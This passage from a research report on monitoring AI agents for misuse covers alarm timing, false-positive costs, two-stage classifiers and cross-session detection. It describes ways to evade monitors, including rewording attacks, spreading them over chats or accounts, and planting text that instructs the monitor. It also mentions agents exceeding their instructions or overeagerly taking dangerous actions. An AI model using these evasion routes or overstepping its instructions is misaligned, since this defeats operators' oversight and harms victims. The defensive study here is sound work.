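A fair comparison would run the monitors on the same attacks and the same innocent conversations, with thresholds set to the same false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends reporting the detection rate at a chosen false-positive rate, because an operator can interrupt only a small share of innocent users. The table of prompted judges uses the same attacks and innocent conversations for every judge, but does not set their thresholds to the same false-positive rate.

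Such a comparison would still leave out attackers who learn how the monitor works. The attacks used to test the trained classifier, DART and ReDiR were fixed in advance, and Crescendo adapted only to the chatbot. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew their detector's reference direction could try to steer a conversation away from it, but they did not test how well that would work.

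## Does the alarm come before the harm?

Most of the detection rates in the previous section include alarms raised at any point in the trajectory. If a monitor flags the refund conversation after turn 8, the attack counts as detected, although the shop has already paid 200 dollars and changed the email address. A monitor that flags every conversation at its first message also detects every attack, but it stops all legitimate work. Its false-positive rate would reveal this problem, but that rate doesn't show how early a monitor flags real attacks.

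### The harm window

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford define a *harm window*. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful. It closes at the tool call with which the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. A *timed detection* is an attack in which the monitor's first alarm falls inside the window, so

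detection rate = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

The main example is a decomposition attack in which a user leads an agent through a phishing campaign against an invented company. The trajectory has 72 messages, including tool results, numbered from 0.

| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a fake email from the IT department | Early |
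| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff | In the window |
| 32 | Sends it | In the window |
| 41–44 | Collects the passwords that staff send back | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to mailing financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Mails the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

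Timed detection doesn't mean that the monitor prevented all harm. An alarm at message 67 could protect the financial data, but by then the agent has already stolen the passwords. In the refund example, if all four claims are false, the window runs from turn 3 to turn 8. The CUSUM alarm at turn 6 falls inside it, but the customer already has 150 dollars by then.

Because only the first alarm counts, a more sensitive monitor can do worse on timed detection. Suppose a monitor gives the draft at message 14 a suspicion score of 7 and the decision to send it at message 25 a score of 9. With a threshold of 8, the first alarm comes at message 25, inside the window. With a threshold of 6, it comes at message 14, which is too early. Lowering the threshold never lowers the detection rate, but it can raise or lower timed detection.

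### What the Oxford benchmark contains

The benchmark has about 6,200 trajectories. The decomposition part contains 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, 583 innocent ones, and a second version of each harmful task with innocent requests inserted between the harmful ones. The prompt-injection part contains 2,828 trajectories based on AgentDojo. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947, which count as innocent. The remaining 1,644 trajectories test how monitors respond when the agent refuses.

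All of this data is synthetic. The open-weight model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote the agent's messages and invented the tool results. Claude Opus 5 marked where the window opens in each decomposition attack, without seeing the attacker's stated goal. It labeled 105 of the 1,164 attacks as having no concretely harmful action, and Pramod and colleagues left those 105 out of the detection and timing figures. A model from another company labeled 40 of the trajectories and marked exactly the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27 of them. Some alarms may therefore just miss the window because the label is uncertain.

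Of the 17 monitor configurations the team tested, 14 were prompted language models and three were ready-made safety classifiers. The prompted monitors scored suspicion from 1 to 10. For the main results, the team let each monitor flag up to 10 percent of innocent trajectories.

### Decomposition attacks

These are the results for four configurations that use Gemma as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Detected | First alarm in the window |
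|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call extracts from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and detection rate has the worst timing in the table. This *content-framed* monitor judges how harmful the conversation's content is. The *action-framed* configuration in the next row reads the same history but rates only what the agent is doing now. It detects almost as many attacks, and its first alarm falls in the window more than twice as often.

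Other models gave similar results. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-framed monitor on ten models, using the attacks without inserted requests, and its timed detection ranged from 43 to 56 percent. Larger models were not much better, with 47 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 52 percent for the 27-billion version. Inserting innocent requests changed timed detection on Gemma by only −5 to +3 percentage points.

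Asking the monitor to reason at length before scoring took a lot of compute and did not reliably help. On Qwen3.6 27B, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and the AUC fell slightly for all four prompts tested. On Gemma, the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04.

### Why content-framed monitors fail on prompt injection

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Detected | First alarm in the window |
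|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 0.521 | – | – |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracted quotations | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The content-framed monitor performs close to chance. Every trajectory in this part of the benchmark, including the innocent ones, contains a planted instruction, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction reacts to both kinds. It gave the maximum score to 63 percent of the innocent trajectories, so no threshold can keep its false-positive rate below 10 percent. The action-framed monitor can separate the two kinds because the agent ignores the instruction in the innocent trajectories and obeys it in the others.

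A closer comparison supports this explanation. Pramod and colleagues took one of the content-framed prompts from the DecomposedHarm study, added the agent's messages to its input and changed it to judge the latest action. The prompt's AUC for prompt injection rose from 0.511 to 0.852 on Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 on Qwen3.6 27B. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on decomposition but 0.803 on injection. Its list of harmful content has no category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

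However, the benchmark has no injection trajectories without a planted instruction, so the AUC of 0.521 doesn't measure how well a content-framed monitor separates attacked runs from clean ones. An operator might also want to know about a malicious document that the agent ignored, because another agent could open it later.

Timing is much easier in injection attacks than in decomposition attacks. The agent says it will follow the injected instruction and then makes the tool call, so the median window is two messages long and the agent does almost nothing suspicious beforehand. The median decomposition window is ten messages long, and a series of preparatory steps often precedes it. But model size matters more for injection. Timed detection by the action-framed monitor rose from 26 percent on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 94 percent on the 27-billion version.

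The team also tried to hide attacks from the monitors by rewording them. A model rewrote the agent's explanations, and in injection attacks the planted text too, but left the harmful actions in place. The model had five attempts per trajectory, with feedback on why the monitor had raised the alarm. At its 10 percent threshold, the action-framed monitor missed none of 40 reworded injection attacks and one of 40 reworded decomposition attacks. The test was limited because the attacker could only edit a finished trajectory, while a live attacker could lead the agent to the same goal through different actions.

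### Why most mistimed alarms are early

Late alarms are rare. The following results are again for decomposition attacks on Gemma, with a threshold that Pramod and colleagues set using separate innocent trajectories.

| What the monitor judges | Early | In the window | Late | Never | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Whole history, tasks | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
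| Whole history, latest action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Extracted quotations | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Some alarms come early because the content-framed monitor scores user messages as well as agent messages. It often flags a harmful request one message before the agent agrees to it, which is too early because the window always opens on an agent message. When the team counted only the scores of agent messages, the monitor's timed detection in the main results rose from 16.6 to 41.0 percent, close to that of the action-framed monitor.

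The other early alarms were mostly about preparation. The team examined 21 alarms that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were for steps such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's login details, which the labeling rules exclude by design. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one was clearly a false alarm, raised when the agent read its own user's mailbox.

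Some early alarms missed the window by only a few messages. With a grace period that also counts alarms up to four messages before the window, timed detection in the main results rises from 49.5 to 63.3 percent for the monitor that uses quotations and from 43.3 to 57.7 percent for the action-framed one. The content-framed monitor gains the most, from 16.6 to 43.8 percent, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first extra message. In more than a third of attacks, even the best configuration raises its first alarm outside this wider window or not at all.

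The timed-detection figures in the table above are lower than the main results by more than 12 points for two of the four configurations, and by almost 12 points for the monitor that uses quotations. For the main results, the team tried every threshold that kept false positives within 10 percent and reported the one that put the most first alarms in the window. An operator who has only innocent conversations to tune on can't tell which threshold that is. Operators usually choose the most sensitive threshold the false-positive limit allows, which catches many attacks but also raises many early alarms.

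Across 500 random divisions of the innocent trajectories, setting the threshold separately lowered timed detection on Gemma by about 12 points on average and left the detection rate unchanged. It also changed the ranking, with the monitor that reads only the latest message averaging 32.7 percent and the action-framed monitor with the whole history averaging 26.0 percent. Reading the history helps a monitor catch more attacks, but it also adds material that can trigger an alarm during preparation. Each threshold came from only 58 innocent trajectories, so an operator with more data could set it more precisely.

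### When the agent refuses

An alarm raised before any harm occurs may be false, because the agent may still refuse. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful trajectories up to the first harmful step and ended each copy with a refusal. The agent in these copies never does anything the benchmark counts as harmful, so every alarm is a false positive.

On most models, the action-framed monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies, roughly three to five times the 10 percent allowed on ordinary innocent trajectories. The alarms came during the preparation, where the text is identical to that of the real attack, and almost never at the refusal. A monitor that flags an attack this early will also flag its copy, because the text so far doesn't show how the agent will answer the next request.

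The content-framed monitor flagged 82 to 99 percent of the copies on nine of the ten models. On most models, it gave the refusal an average suspicion score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When the agent declines and explains that the requests look like fraud, the monitor apparently treats the explanation as further evidence of fraud.

Whether these are false positives depends on what the operator wants to find. The user asked for something harmful, and a shop may well want to know about a customer who tried to defraud it and failed. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor meant to detect harmful requests could reasonably flag these conversations, but they object that the alarms take up reviewers' time on cases where the agent needed no help.

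### Is an early alarm an error or a warning?

An alarm at this stage could be called an error because preparation often has an innocent explanation. A company's security staff might ask for the same fake IT email to train their colleagues. If the monitor stops the agent at the draft, it blocks that work too, and the operator may never learn whether the user meant harm.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) give no credit for an alarm raised before the agent first departs from its task. They tested monitors on synthetic records of programming agents, with 108 harmful runs and 108 matched clean ones that the monitors' developers had not used. A set of 847 pattern rules detected 86 percent of the harmful runs, but only 23 percent of those detections came within three steps after the departure, compared with 24 percent for choosing a step at random. On average, the rules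 raised the alarm five steps before anything went wrong, and they also flagged 78 percent of the clean runs. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini detected 95 percent of the harmful runs, with 89 percent of those detections within the three steps, and flagged 5.6 percent of the clean runs.

For the pattern rules, the early alarms were clearly errors. But this result doesn't carry over to decomposition attacks, because the agents in *StepShield* work normally until they suddenly do something harmful, so there is nothing to warn about beforehand. In the phishing example, the user is already carrying out a plan when the agent writes the draft, so an alarm at that point can correctly flag the user before the agent has done harm. The three-step allowance can also be too generous, since an agent can delete a database in one step.

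Treating early alarms as warnings is easiest to justify when the response is mild. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor that can let an action proceed, ask for clarification or stop the agent. The monitor can intervene from the point when the risk first becomes visible, which can be well before the harmful action. During training, it earned 1 point for asking at that point, half a point for stopping and −1 for letting the action proceed. At the last step where the harm was still preventable, only stopping earned a point. In the refund example, such a monitor could have the agent request a photo of the broken item at turn 5, which would take an honest customer a minute.

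Gu and colleagues count an intervention as early if it comes two or more steps before the last chance to prevent the harm. Their 4-billion-parameter monitor first intervened early in 19.5 percent of 1,260 unsafe trajectories, at the last chance or one step before it in 59 percent, and too late or never in 21 percent. Across five benchmarks, it also interrupted 20 percent of safe trajectories. The monitor judged recorded runs that ended as soon as it asked a question, so the test can't show whether an honest user's answer would have let the work continue. Operators would need that evidence most to conclude that early alarms disrupt honest users little.

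The disagreement is therefore partly about what the alarm triggers. An alarm at the draft email is hard to justify if it ends the session, but it may be worth having if it prompts a question or closer monitoring, provided it doesn't go off so often that people ignore it.

### Self-published claims of early detection

In *The Trajectory Problem*, a post in the Controlled Agency newsletter, the security researcher Miracle Owolabi reports that a monitor that tracked whole sessions caught 76.9 percent of 130 gradual escalations, with no false positives. Its alarms came an average of 5.3 turns before the critical turn. A filter that checked single requests caught none of the escalations before that turn.

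Owolabi acknowledges that the conversations are synthetic, that keywords determine the scores and that a different mix of attacks would change the result. The filter caught no attacks in time partly by definition, because its threshold was the score of the critical turn. With a much lower threshold, it caught 36.2 percent in time. The post doesn't report how many innocent conversations were tested, so the absence of false positives could rest on very few. It also doesn't report what the monitor was reacting to 5.3 turns ahead. The pattern rules in *StepShield* raised the alarm about as far in advance because they were reacting to ordinary code.

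## What do false alarms cost in real traffic?

The Oxford benchmark let monitors flag up to 10 percent of innocent trajectories. At that limit, a service with a million innocent conversations a day would get 100,000 false alarms. Even a much lower rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic.

### From detection rate to precision

Suppose a share p of all conversations are attacks. A monitor with detection rate d and false-positive rate f correctly flags p × d of all conversations and wrongly flags (1 − p) × f of them. This gives

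precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Corll's phrase-matching formula has a detection rate of 90.8 percent and a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. The table below applies these rates to a service with a million conversations a day.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks flagged per day | False alarms per day | Reviews per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in Corll's test | 49,940 | 11,340 | 61,280 | 81.5% |
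| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 11,988 | 12,896 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 11,999 | 12,090 | 0.75% |

The precision of 81.5 percent depends on how many attacks Corll put into the test, though Corll treats it as evidence that the phrase lists are specific enough for production use. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and each review takes three minutes, finding 91 attacks a day would take about 605 hours of review, which is full-time work for 76 people.

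Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would increase precision in the last row only from 0.75 to 0.83 percent. For half of the flagged conversations to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 innocent conversations. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, an operator would need to observe about 33,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm.

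*Accuracy*, the share of all conversations that a monitor classifies correctly, can be high despite this problem. Corll's formula had an accuracy of 98.4 percent in the test. At a base rate of one in 10,000, its accuracy would be 98.8 percent, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99 percent.

### Many checks in one conversation

In long conversations, even a very low false-alarm rate per turn adds up. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent conversation of 50 turns is

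1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

In a million such conversations, about 49,000 would trigger a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate for whole conversations at 0.1 percent, the operator would have to lower the rate per turn to about 0.002 percent.

If errors tend to repeat within a conversation, the expected number of alarms stays at 50,000 per million conversations, but the alarms affect fewer people. With an average of five alarms per affected conversation, the monitor would flag 10,000 conversations, or 1 percent.

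Monitors that score text while a model is writing it run far more checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that produces a score at every token. One stray high score could stop an entire answer, so the researchers trained the monitor on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use it keeps a running average.

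### What Snowflake found among its alarms

Snowflake, a company that sells data and AI software, published a rare count of alarms from real traffic in October 2026. Its detector reads an agent's whole trajectory and looks mainly for users who direct an agent towards a cyberattack. Reviewers examined 610 flagged internal sessions.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
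| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision among the flagged sessions was therefore at least 3.4 percent, and would be 8.0 percent if all the candidates and unresolved cases were real. The authorized work included security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which can involve the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

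The review does not measure missed attacks, because reviewers saw only the sessions the detector selected. Precision would be the same however many attacks the other sessions contained. Snowflake says the figures do not represent accuracy in production. The confirmed cases also include agents that exceeded their instructions and attempts that other controls blocked, so fewer than 21 may have been successful misuse by a person.

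In another version of the post, Snowflake reports that the system processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent, or at most about 36 a day. A small team could review that many even if nearly all were false alarms.

That version also describes a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff. The system flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary software development that resembled network scanning. Three reasoning models then reread every trajectory, including the unflagged ones, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This check can find attacks the system missed, unless all three models miss them too, but Snowflake does not report the check's results.

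### Production rates at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published refusal rates for classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations from Claude's website and app, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

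Cunningham and colleagues tested newer versions. The last row of the table shows their final system, which they ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, input and output checked separately | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
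| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Most of the drop that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent, did not come from the final design. Their own rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073 percent of queries. The final design also refused slightly more queries than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it needs less compute. The weakness rates are uncertain because they are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries.

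The 0.05 percent includes any correct refusals, so at most 500 in a million queries were wrongly refused. But this is a rate per query, and independent errors at that rate would affect about 2.5 percent of conversations with 50 queries. The rate also comes from a narrow topic. A monitor for refund fraud has to classify ordinary complaints, which resemble fraud much more often than ordinary chats resemble weapons research.

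OpenAI has published less about its false-alarm rates. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI monitor that reads the whole trajectory of a long-running agent and can pause the agent. The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often, but gives no figures for either version.

### What a second stage does to both rates

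An operator can screen everything with a cheap monitor and send only the flagged cases to a more expensive one. If the second monitor has to confirm every alarm, an attack must get past neither stage unnoticed to count as detected, so

detection rate = share of attacks the first stage flags × share of those the second confirms

The false-positive rate multiplies in the same way, so adding a second stage at fixed thresholds lowers both rates. The design is worthwhile if the second stage removes many false alarms and few true detections.

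Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures both effects. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for the user's approval with a two-stage classifier. The first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding.

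| | Harmless real tool calls blocked (10,000 calls tested) | Dangerous real actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms and lost about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine missed actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

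In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Those dangerous actions came from an agent that was too eager to help, so the user's wishes were a good guide to what it should do. In the refund example, the user wants something the agent shouldn't do, so the rates could be quite different.

A second stage also saves computation. In the third system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier runs on all traffic and a larger one runs on only about 10 percent of it. The small classifier uses about a third as much computation per query, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the larger classifier on everything would take. Because the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that total, they replaced it with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activations the protected model has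 already computed. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores, so the probe's score still affects the result after it passes a case on.

Snowflake's second stage has a different advantage, because it receives information the first lacks, such as a person's role and what they are allowed to test. In a three-week trial with authorized security testers, the first assessment linked every participant to risky activity. After taking their permissions into account, the system sent no alerts. More reasoning about the same text could not have settled these cases, since an authorized test and a real attack can look identical. But relying on permissions would also make it harder to catch a tester who misused them.

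### When people check the alarms

People often serve as the last stage of review, and low precision can make them worse at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions while working on programming tasks. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

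Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A trained fraud reviewer who deals only with flagged cases should do better. But if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer at the shop would see 132 innocent conversations for every attack and could develop the same habit. If reviewers recognized only half of the attacks sent to them, a monitor that detects 90.8 percent of attacks would lead to action on only 45.4 percent.

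### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary activity resembles an attack. Suppose one customer in 100 does work that triggers the monitor in half of their conversations, while everyone else triggers it in 0.7 percent of theirs. The average false alarm rate is still about 1.2 percent, although the monitor is nearly unusable for the first group.

Security staff are the clearest example of people whose work sets off false alarms, as Snowflake's review found. The weapons classifiers may also flag scientists' harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

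Fiction writers trigger monitors that look for particular phrases. Corll's false alarms included role play and creative writing with authority figures, whose dialogue can match the category for claims of official approval. A monitor could learn to recognize fiction, but an attacker can also present a request as a story.

Customers who persist with a valid complaint are the hardest group for a shop to separate from attackers, because attackers also apply repeated pressure. Corll's bonus for near-identical messages doesn't apply to short ones, so asking "where is my refund?" four times doesn't trigger it. The bonus still blocks a customer who keeps pasting a long complaint, perhaps after the shop has failed to help. In such a case, the courier's delivery record would help more than the wording, just as permissions helped clear Snowflake's testers.

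### What each response costs an innocent user

The same false alarm can cost a customer a minute or an account, depending on how the operator responds.

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Weakness against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for review | Waiting, perhaps overnight | The attacker can wait too |
| Extra verification | Time, and loss of some privacy | A thief may hold stolen documents |
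| Refusal of one action | A valid refund is delayed or lost | The attacker can try another request |
| Suspension | Loss of the whole service | The attacker can open another account |

When auto mode's classifier blocks a call, the session continues, and the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the task. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per call, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a 33 percent chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical, but Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks the user to step in, or stops the program if no user is present.

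Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked call in about 10 percent of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from wrong ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, wrong blocks alone would affect about 10 percent of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls.

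OpenAI's long-running agents pause after an alarm, and the user can examine the work and let it continue. That is reasonable when the alarm is about the agent's own behavior. If the alarm is about possible manipulation by the user, the same option would let an attacker dismiss it, so someone else has to decide whether the agent continues.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a stronger response, in which OpenAI sent requests for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 if classifiers detected suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no rate. Users could report mistakes, and could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. The checks initially applied to accounts, but OpenAI planned to apply most of them to individual requests, which would limit how much of a person's work one false alarm disrupts.

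Verification places its own burden on users. OpenAI's listed requirements for individual security users include an identity check, stronger account protection and hardware security keys. According to OpenAI, approved defenders then meet fewer refusals in permitted work such as malware analysis, while its safeguards still block activities such as stealing credentials. Meeting these requirements takes considerable effort for a professional who needs the model every day, and is far too much to ask of a customer reporting a scratched parcel.

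A shop can compare responses by their cost per attack stopped. At the rates in the first table, the monitor flags about 13 innocent customers for each attack when one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and about 132 when one in 10,000 is. Suppose asking for a photo stops the attack and costs each innocent customer the equivalent of 50 cents in time. Even at the lower base rate, that comes to 66 dollars per attack, less than the 200 dollars lost in the refund example. If a suspension costs each innocent customer the equivalent of 20 dollars, the total is about 264 dollars per attack at the higher base rate and 2,640 at the lower one. The shop could justify suspensions only for much larger losses, or after a second stage had removed most of the false alarms.

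### The privacy cost of reading whole conversations

A monitor that rereads the conversation has to store earlier turns, which may contain addresses, health details or business secrets, while a filter for single messages can delete each message after scoring it. Low precision also exposes more of this information to human reviewers. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the reviewers in the first table would read about 12,000 innocent customers' conversations every day.

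Business customers have objected to keeping such records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company deletes eligible customers' prompts and answers after processing them. Its safety systems for these customers checked each interaction separately, which misses risks that appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic has since announced that companies will be able to keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

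OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems examine related interactions while the content stays on the customer's servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal. Unless the customer shares more, OpenAI has little evidence for judging whether an alarm was false. When it announced the system, OpenAI was still testing it with early customers and had not published the technical details. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention is available only to eligible API customers.

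Operators can also limit what the monitor reads. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities before passing a trajectory to its models, and stops processing a session if a final scan still finds sensitive data. It stores the identities separately so that authorized reviewers can follow up on an alarm. A CUSUM monitor could keep less, since after scoring a turn it needs only one running number per conversation. But if the shop deleted the turns, a reviewer could not check whether the alarm was correct, and a customer who appealed would have no record to cite.

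## What if the attack is spread over several sessions or accounts?

Every action counter and running score uses only evidence from within some unit, such as one session, one user's account or a whole organisation. In the refund example, the CUSUM monitor raised its alarm at turn 6 because it kept one running sum for the whole conversation. If the customer spreads the same eight turns over three chats, and each turn gets the same score as before, the sum restarts at zero in each chat.

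| Chat | Turns | Refunds | Highest running sum (alarm at 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4–6 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 7–8 | 1 | 0.11 |

No chat triggers the alarm or exceeds a session cap of three refunds, but the customer gets 200 dollars and a new email address on the account.

A larger unit would catch this customer but would also combine the records of innocent people. If 40 employees order through one business account, four refunds in a day may only mean that a delivery went badly.

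### Remembering one user's suspicious requests

An operator can keep a record of each user across sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) introduces a test for such records. The test has 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions, all multiple-choice and on dangerous subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidates, and the researchers kept about 1 percent, choosing questions that several capable models answered alike, a safety-trained Claude model refused, and weaker models usually got wrong.

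The attacker in the test has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses the question. In a decomposition attack, the weak model sends the strong one a series of harmless-looking questions and uses the replies to choose an answer to the original multiple-choice question. With GPT-5 as the strong model, the attack raised the share of correct answers in biology from 1.3 to 50.6 percent. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing.

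The harmless-looking questions were hard to detect one at a time. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.76 on them, even after training on a fifth of the data, compared with 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks. The innocent prompts came from related questions that models normally answer, so a prompt's subject was little help in telling the two apart.

Brown and colleagues then simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts each. A monitor that reads only a user's latest prompts misses the harmful ones if the user sends enough filler after them. Their monitor instead stores the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, regardless of age, and has a language model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard.

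The stored prompts helped most when harmful prompts were rare. With them, at a detection rate of 90 percent, precision stayed between 13 and 19 percent as the share of harmful prompts fell from one in 10 to one in 4,000, so more than four in five alarms were still false. When the monitor judged each prompt on its own, precision fell from 16 percent to almost zero over the same range. The paper doesn't give a usable false-positive rate, because the figures under that heading equal one minus precision.

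### A short memory or the full log

Storing everything instead of 30 prompts doesn't necessarily help an operator. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated agents with tools, including customer-support agents. Its benchmark has two versions, each with 28 innocent scenarios and 26 attacks spread over several sessions.

A judge that read one session at a time flagged all 26 attacks in the first version. For the second version, a model reworded the flagged sessions but kept the details that connect them, such as file paths and web addresses. The judge then detected only about half as many attacks. A monitor that read the log of all sessions at once also lost about half of its detection rate, although the logs fit easily within the model's input limit. A memory that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments and passed them to the same model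 remained the most effective.

The test is small and used only Claude models as monitors, so it is better evidence about the general design than about how much any particular monitor would catch. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, also warns that pieces of text that are harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor when the sessions are joined. An attacker can also open a final session to claim that the earlier ones were an authorized drill. The benchmark counts an alarm withdrawn on that basis as a missed attack, because the monitor cannot check the claim.

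### Grouping similar requests across accounts

Per-user records don't help if the attacker opens several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that compares requests across all accounts. They cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted thirty victims and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

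The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and converts its text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the request to the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster saves its most suspicious requests. When one request scores high, or several moderate scores in a cluster add up to a threshold, a language model reads the saved requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

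The test used 50 cybersecurity tasks hidden in recorded programming and web traffic. One model had divided the tasks among several others. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor reads | Attacks detected | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
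| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

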